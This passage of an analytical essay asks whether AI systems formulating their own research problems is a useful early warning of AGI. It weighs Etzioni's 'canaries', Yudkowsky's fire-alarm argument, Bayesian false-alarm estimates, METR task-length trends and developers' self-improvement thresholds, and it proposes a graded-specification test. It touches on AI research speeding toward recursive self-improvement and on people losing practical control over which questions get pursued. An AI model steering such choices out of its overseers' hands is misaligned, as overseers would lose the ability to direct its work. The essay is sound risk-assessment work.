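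Research can speed up a lot while people keep choosing the questions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report estimating that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing research and development probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Google DeepMind seems to have changed its view of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up from AI, but The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article uses the term to mean AI systems helping scientists design, train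 and debug successor systems, which doesn't require the AI to decide what the research is for.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

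Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), he says the discovery is "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic responds in *The New York Times*'s *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

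Even if Anthropic is right about that, its answer doesn't address Mestre's main suspicion. Without access to the Copenhagen work, the agents could still have followed detailed instructions from a biologist who knew where to look. But two groups searching the same kind of data for the same kind of system may also simply find the same thing.

That last possibility would clear Anthropic of copying, but it would also make the discovery weaker evidence that Claude can formulate research problems. If specialists in Copenhagen were already asking the question, Claude's achievement was to search enormous databases quickly, which is impressive but different from thinking of something new to look for.

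The original instructions would settle much of the dispute. Agents told to "look for anything unusual in these databases" would have to do nearly all of the formulation themselves, while agents told to "look for enzymes that sit next to repeated DNA, as in CRISPR" would have a well-defined search. Anthropic would also need to say how many other candidates the agents returned and who picked this one. It could then rerun the search several times with vaguer instructions to see how often the agents find the same system. Until then, it is reasonable to credit Claude with carrying out the search and to leave open who formulated the problem.

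### Who decides which mathematics matters

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton mathematician Mark Braverman (2026) argues that one part of problem selection will always belong to people, because "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". Most theorems have no direct practical use, so in his view their importance comes from the value that people give them. When proofs were hard, mathematicians could judge a result largely by its difficulty or by whether it advanced an established goal, and they rarely had to argue openly about what was worth knowing. Now that machines can prove difficult theorems on demand, mathematicians have to argue about this openly.

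Braverman's claim is about authority, not AI's ability to pose good problems. He says that mathematicians aren't in a contest to stay ahead of AI, even at proposing good questions, and he is happy for them to use AI to explore and evaluate ideas. Even if a model proposed better questions than any mathematician, it would still be up to people to decide whether they cared about the answers. His claim is compatible with the warning in *Math after AI* (2026) that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed.

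If, as Braverman argues, the value of a question depends on what people care about, then people's preferences are a reasonable answer key for a benchmark like TASTE, not just a stand-in for something more objective. A model that scored 100% would then be excellent at predicting which questions people value, but the score would give it no more authority to choose them.

The argument is strongest for pure mathematics. In medicine, people decide that saving lives matters, but it is largely a matter of fact which research question would save the most lives if answered. A model could predict this better than any doctor, and a hospital would be wrong to ignore it just to assert its authority. Most AI research is closer to medicine, because people usually want answers so they can build something that works.

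People can also keep formal authority over which questions to pursue while a model makes the choice in practice. This happens if the model proposes a hundred questions and mathematicians always pursue the ten it ranks highest. To measure this, researchers could have mathematicians rank a set of questions on their own, then show each of them a different random ranking, labelled as the model's, and see how far they move towards it. If they follow whatever ranking they are shown, they are no longer choosing the questions themselves.

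## Whether autonomous problem formulation is a useful warning sign

People still choose most of the questions that AI systems work on. In February 2020 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued that AI systems starting to choose their own questions would be an early sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly everything. In his *MIT Technology Review* article, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", he called such signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground because bad air would harm the birds first.

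His canaries were the automatic formulation of learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) presents the idea as a practical middle path between treating the danger as immediate and dismissing it.

### The case for watching problem formulation

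Etzioni explained the first canary in a conversation published as Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He argued that saying machines learn is like saying baby penguins fish, when their parents catch the fish, chew it up and feed it to them. People define the problem and the representation, and the machine does only the last part, finding statistical patterns in the data, though he accepted that it does this superhumanly well. He called AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol a human victory because people had done the earlier parts.

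Even if current systems are very strong, the arrival of one that could frame its own tasks would matter more than another benchmark record. If people have to frame every new task, AI can spread to new subjects only as fast as people can do the framing. A system that framed its own tasks could move between subjects without human help, possibly including AI research.

Etzioni concluded that as long as the canaries are alive, AGI is still hypothetical and "decades, maybe even centuries out". He also concluded that once one collapses, there will be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do.

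A sign can support both conclusions only if people can define it in advance and it appears early enough to act on. It should also rarely appear when advanced AI is still far away, and be hard to explain away when it does appear.

### Saying in advance what would count

Etzioni told Stanford that the warning sign would be a program that chooses what to learn, labels the data and writes the loss function, the formula that measures a model's error during training. That was fairly specific for 2020, but as of late 2026 it is unclear whether the sign has appeared.

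A model writes reward functions in *Eureka*, another proposes its own training tasks in *Absolute Zero*, and Fujimura's coding agent finds its own research questions. Someone who thinks AGI is near could say that these systems do what Etzioni described. A sceptic could answer that people still chose the measure of success, the kinds of task or the research area. Both would be right, because Etzioni didn't say how much people could still contribute or how good the machine's problems had to be.

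An early reply on LessWrong, a discussion site where many members worry about AI risk, was slightly stricter. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* agreed that automatic formulation would be a canary, but called for an impressive example of an AI doing it "organically". This requirement rules out trivial cases, but people could argue for years about what "organically" means.

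A usable definition must state what the system starts with, what help people may give, how many attempts count and who judges the problems. For example, a system might get a hospital's records and no hints, and ten specialists might judge whether the problems it picks are as worthwhile as those a colleague picks from the same records. Etzioni's canary, as he stated it, fails the first test, but this is its easiest fault to fix.

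### How much time the sign would leave

The LessWrong reply's main objection is about timing. If AGI is probably very close once the canary collapses, people should start preparing earlier. The author compares Etzioni's plan to cutting the budget for pandemic preparation until a local outbreak starts to spread. Waiting is safe only if

time from the sign to AGI > time to agree that it has appeared + time to prepare

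Suppose the sign comes four years before AGI, people argue about it for one year, and preparation then takes six. Preparation would finish three years after AGI arrived, even though the sign worked. Etzioni didn't estimate any of these times, so he was assuming that the warning would leave "ample" time.

He also compared preparing for a very unlikely disaster to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward should decide what we do. The reply argues that AGI arriving soon is much more likely than many disasters people prepare for, such as a house fire.

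Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, finds that Etzioni would apparently agree with the people he criticizes if his "canaries", or warning signs, gave less warning than he expects. Etzioni accepted that superintelligence would put unprepared people in great danger, and that a machine passing the full Turing test would come too late as a warning. A commenter on the post compares waiting for a canary to getting an assignment in August, due in March, and deciding to start when it snows, which suggests that March is coming but doesn't help with the assignment.

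Waiting has some merit, though, because safety work done for expert systems in 1980 would probably have helped little with language models, and some work is much easier once people can see what the dangerous systems look like. But a reader of the LessWrong reply points out that knowing which research path leads to AI that people can use safely is valuable only long before AGI. It seems sensible to do the cheap, slow work now and save the expensive measures until a warning sign appears.

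Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, offer a more systematic way to find early warning signs, which they call canaries. Their method starts with a specific event that people want to be warned about. Experts list milestones on the way to it, then draw arrows between them, where an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, or those that must be reached before something important can happen.

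The paper illustrates its method with a map based on interviews with 25 experts about what machine learning lacked. Its authors drew the map themselves, so it shows how the method works more than what experts believe. The map yielded three candidate warning signs: representations that separate a situation into reusable parts, flexible memory, and the ability to posit things that can't be seen, such as another person's intentions. Problem formulation is not among them.

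It is debatable where autonomous problem formulation belongs on such a map. If it lets a system create its own training and direct its own research, it has arrows leading to other important milestones and would give early warning. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly at deciding what evidence would settle a question and at recognising when an approach had failed. If a system needs these abilities before it can formulate problems, most of the arrows point towards problem formulation, which would make it one of the last milestones. I think the second map fits the evidence better, because current models are already strong at solving problems that other people pose. Autonomous problem formulation may still appear before AGI, but probably not decades before.

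Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes some delay between milestones, and that in some cases a canary could lead to very rapid progress. They also warn that mapping the milestones could speed up the research by showing people what to work on.

### What a false alarm would cost

Bayes' rule shows how much the sign should change someone's mind:

chance that AGI is near, given the sign = (prior × chance of the sign if near) / [prior × chance of the sign if near + (1 − prior) × chance of the sign if not near]

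Suppose someone's prior, their estimate before looking for the sign, is a 10% chance that AGI is near, meaning within five years. Suppose also that the sign has an 80% chance of appearing if AGI is near and a 30% chance if it isn't. Seeing the sign then raises the estimate to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or about 23%. If the sign has a 60% chance of appearing when AGI isn't near, the estimate rises only to about 13%.

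| Chance of the sign if AGI is near | Chance of the sign if it isn't | Estimate if the sign appears | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 64% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 23% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 13% | 9% |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with Etzioni's argument. AI research could speed up greatly while people still choose the questions, so AGI might be near without any AI formulating its own problems. If the sign appears only 40% of the time when AGI is near, its absence lowers the estimated probability that AGI is near from 10% to 9%. That absence would then be no reason to think that AGI is decades away.

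The prior isn't solid either. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, cites a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Others, asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, gave 121 years. (A reader suggests that the second group's answers came out later because they had first gone through a series of easier occupations.)

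AM and Eurisko are the obvious historical cases for estimating the rate of false alarms. Both seemed to formulate some of their own problems, but no AGI followed within thirty years. For a rough estimate, 1975 to 2009 can be divided into seven five-year periods, and AGI was more than five years away in all of them. AM falls in the first period and Eurisko in the second, so the sign appeared in two of seven, or 29%, which is close to the 0.3 in the example.

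The match provides little reassurance. If we start with no view about the false-alarm rate, two cases in seven give a 95% interval of about 9 to 65%. With the other numbers unchanged, the estimate after seeing the sign could be anything from 12 to 51%. The two programs are also closer to one case than two, because the same man wrote both and he developed the second from the first. Using ten-year periods instead of five-year ones would also change the rate.

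We could also decide that neither program should count, since Lenat supplied AM's concepts and reviewed Eurisko's work. The record would then be zero false alarms in seven, but the interval would still run up to 37%. A stricter definition makes false alarms rarer but also makes the sign appear later. For example, requiring a program to succeed in a subject its builders hadn't prepared for would have excluded AM, which did poorly at geometry, but it would also delay the alarm for a dangerous system that had so far worked in only one field.

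The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how people would respond to them. Cremer and Whittlestone think slightly overspending on monitoring false positives is better than missing an important change. An estimate of 13% is more than enough to justify closer monitoring, but it would be a weak reason to halt all AI development.

### Why people may not agree that it has happened

Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued against waiting for signs more than two years before Etzioni's article. He begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish. A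 fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so it becomes socially acceptable to leave.

He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm. There may be warning signs, but people will always be able to dispute them, partly because the first impressive things that AI does will tend to be those whose difficulty people overestimated most. When the program Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought.

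Problem formulation is very open to this kind of reinterpretation. AM looked like a program inventing mathematics until Lenat correctly explained how much its results depended on Lisp, and nobody should have treated it as a warning sign. But someone can nearly always find a human decision behind a machine's question, such as a sentence in the prompt or a choice of training data. Experiments can show which of these explanations are right. For example, a sentence in the prompt doesn't explain the questions if changing it hardly affects their quality.

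Yudkowsky also gives examples of inventors who misjudged how close they were to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. These examples show that experts can miss a breakthrough they are about to make, but not how often they do. Inventors who said "fifty years" and were right, or who never succeeded, make less memorable stories. Yudkowsky grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but argues that the two situations feel the same to the people in them.

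His argument against expecting universal agreement is stronger than his argument against looking for signs. A sign can raise a careful person's estimate from 10% to 23% even if experts still disagree. People can also make an alarm easier to recognise by agreeing beforehand how they will respond to it. One reader of his essay points out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and suggests training people to respond to a chosen advance in AI.

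Yudkowsky's question to a panel of AI experts is a good start. He asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody would manage within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense. Answers like these would be much harder to explain away later if they were written down and dated.

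### How Etzioni's other canaries have fared

Winograd schemas were also Etzioni's example of a limited Turing test. Each is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the machine has to say what the pronoun refers to. People get about 92% right. A team at Etzioni's institute had reported 90.1% for a model in 2019, before his article came out, so models were already close to human accuracy when he named this canary. The same team suspected that models were exploiting quirks in the wording and built a harder set, on which the models did much worse.

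Other versions of the test followed. Etzioni told Stanford that he would begin a serious Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and in March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 1,410 out of 1,600. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a model and then say which was human. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt included an instruction to act as a particular kind of person, and 36% without that instruction, so a good part of its success came from human framing.

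Self-driving cars came next, and they arrived gradually. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, the same month Stanford published Etzioni's remark that such cars were further away than people had thought. By September 2026 the service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

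Whether Waymo's cars are "fully" self-driving depends on the definition. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo was still expanding area by area in October 2026. The company decides where the cars can operate. A car that could drive anywhere a person can would be stronger evidence of general ability.

The warning sign of AI doctors is harder to assess. In the 2024 study by Goh and colleagues, a model working alone diagnosed written cases better than the doctors did, but someone had already examined the patients and decided which facts to write down. An AI that did the whole job would have to do that too, and to notice when a patient has come in about the wrong symptom. The warning sign has appeared for written cases, but there is much less evidence about the rest of the job.

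Limited language tests came first, followed roughly by driving within chosen areas and then diagnosis from prepared cases, with problem formulation well behind. Etzioni listed formulation first, but anyone who had waited for it would have ignored the other signs for years.

None of these events settled the argument. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* notes that AI has reached several proposed milestones, including Go, driving and the Turing test, without many people concluding that AGI was imminent. Some of that caution was reasonable. Commenters on Englander's post had suggested that driving might need little more than extra data and driving-specific tricks, in which case success would be weak evidence about AGI. The Winograd result deserved more attention than it got, because the same kind of language model went on to improve very quickly. But the collapses of several canaries are not independent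 evidence. Suppose each of two signs has a 0.8 chance of appearing if AGI is imminent and a 0.3 chance if it is not. If the signs were independent, seeing both would raise a 10% prior to 44%. If both appeared because of the same advance in language models, the second would add almost nothing to the 23% reached after the first.

### Harm that needs no formulation

AI can do great harm even when people choose all the problems it works on. An attacker can choose a target and let agents find a way in. In Anthropic's work on breaking ciphers, a person kept Claude on the chosen target, which made the model more effective. A government that felt safe because AI still needed human direction would be overlooking the people who might misuse it.

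Etzioni could fairly reply that his canary was meant to show how close much more capable AI is, not to measure every danger. In the same Stanford conversation, he was very worried about forged text, audio and video, which already didn't require AGI. Cremer and Whittlestone also choose different signs for different events. In their example about manipulating voters, the sign might be progress in detecting emotion in text, because this could lead to better chatbots, which would make manipulation cheaper.

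The reply does limit what anyone can conclude from the absence of autonomous problem formulation. That absence may be evidence about the pace of progress, but not about whether today's systems are safe in the hands of people who want to misuse them.

### Task length and research thresholds

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR measure AI progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. They reported in 2025 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, models would go from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month in about two and a half years.

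METR's task-length measure does better than Etzioni's canary on most of the tests. METR defined it in advance, it gives a number for every new model, and a trend is harder to dismiss than a single event. Its weakness is that people write the tasks and the scoring. A model could reliably complete month-long assignments and still be unable to choose which one to start. Task length therefore shows how much work people can hand over, but it is weak evidence of whether they still need to decide what the work is.

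AI developers also set thresholds for AI research in their safety frameworks, which they revise often. The thresholds determine when a company will add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's April 2025 version gave two alternative signs that a model had reached the most serious level of self-improvement. The first, which OpenAI called a leading indicator, was an agent that does research better than human scientists. The second, which it called a lagging indicator, was a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a lower threshold, at which AI could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

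These thresholds are useful because the developers tied them to actions in advance, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thought nobody would do. They also track the pace of research directly, whether or not people choose the questions. But a fivefold speed-up is a late warning, because if preparation takes a year, AI will advance in that year as much as it used to in five. The speed is also hard to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic is very uncertain, and Google DeepMind's public account of AI's role in its own progress changed within two months. The company that would have to stop is also usually the one measuring, so it has a reason to explain the result away.

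Problem formulation is therefore a poor replacement for task length or research speed as an indicator, but it would add information that both leave out. Task length doesn't show who set the task, and research speed doesn't show why research got faster. If AI research doubled in speed while people still chose every question, the number of good questions they could ask might eventually limit it, but that limit would be gone if models chose the questions too.

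### Giving the same task with less and less specification

A more useful version of Etzioni's canary would measure how much human specification a model still needs. Researchers would write a set of hard tasks at several levels of detail and test every new model and human experts at each level. Different copies of the model and different experts would get each version of a task, so that none of them could learn the question from a more detailed version.

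The polite model whose arithmetic got worse can serve as an example. The scores below are invented ratings, out of 100, of how useful other experts find the final result when they don't know who produced it.

| What people supply | Instruction | Older model | Newer model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, method and test | Train five copies on these amounts of polite text and give each this arithmetic test | 80 | 90 | 85 |
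| Question and test | Find out why arithmetic got worse, using this test | 65 | 88 | 80 |
| Question only | Find out why arithmetic got worse | 35 | 70 | 75 |
| Situation only | Here are the model, its training records and its results. Find something worth fixing | 10 | 30 | 60 |

The newer model beats the experts on the first row but scores only half as high as they do on the last. An ordinary benchmark would report only the first row. As a share of the first-row score, the last-row score is 13% for the older model, 33% for the newer one and 71% for the experts. Because human experts also do worse with less information, the models' shares should be compared with 71%, not 100%. Researchers should publish the scores as well as the shares, because a model could raise its share by getting worse at the fully specified version.

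Parts of this test already exist. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on some of their research tasks, which removed the measure of success. The experiments that shortened office instructions or replaced bug reports with vague summaries removed other parts of the specification. Nobody seems to have removed the parts one at a time on the same tasks and followed the results across several generations of models.

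The test's tasks should come from unpublished work, and some of the situations should contain nothing worth fixing. The tasks should also cover several unrelated subjects, and the model's developers shouldn't know beforehand which ones, since AM's success depended so much on its starting concepts. Graders must be able to reward a good problem that the task's writers hadn't thought of, or the last row would only measure how well a model guesses what the writers had in mind.

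The test would be expensive, but a large developer or a government institute could afford it. Kirgis and colleagues allowed each agent $3,000 of model use. At that rate, 20 tasks at four levels would cost up to $240,000 per model, not including computing and expert graders.

This version can be defined in advance, and its middle rows should give earlier warning than a single yes-or-no canary. A developer could commit to begin preparing when a model matches the experts with only the question, and to take stronger measures when it comes close to them with only the situation. The time between those two thresholds is unknown, and one new model could pass both. The false-alarm rate will also be unknown until researchers have several years of results. For now, a sudden improvement on the last row in one subject would be a reason to test other subjects quickly, and the same improvement in three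 or four subjects would be a good reason to raise the estimate.
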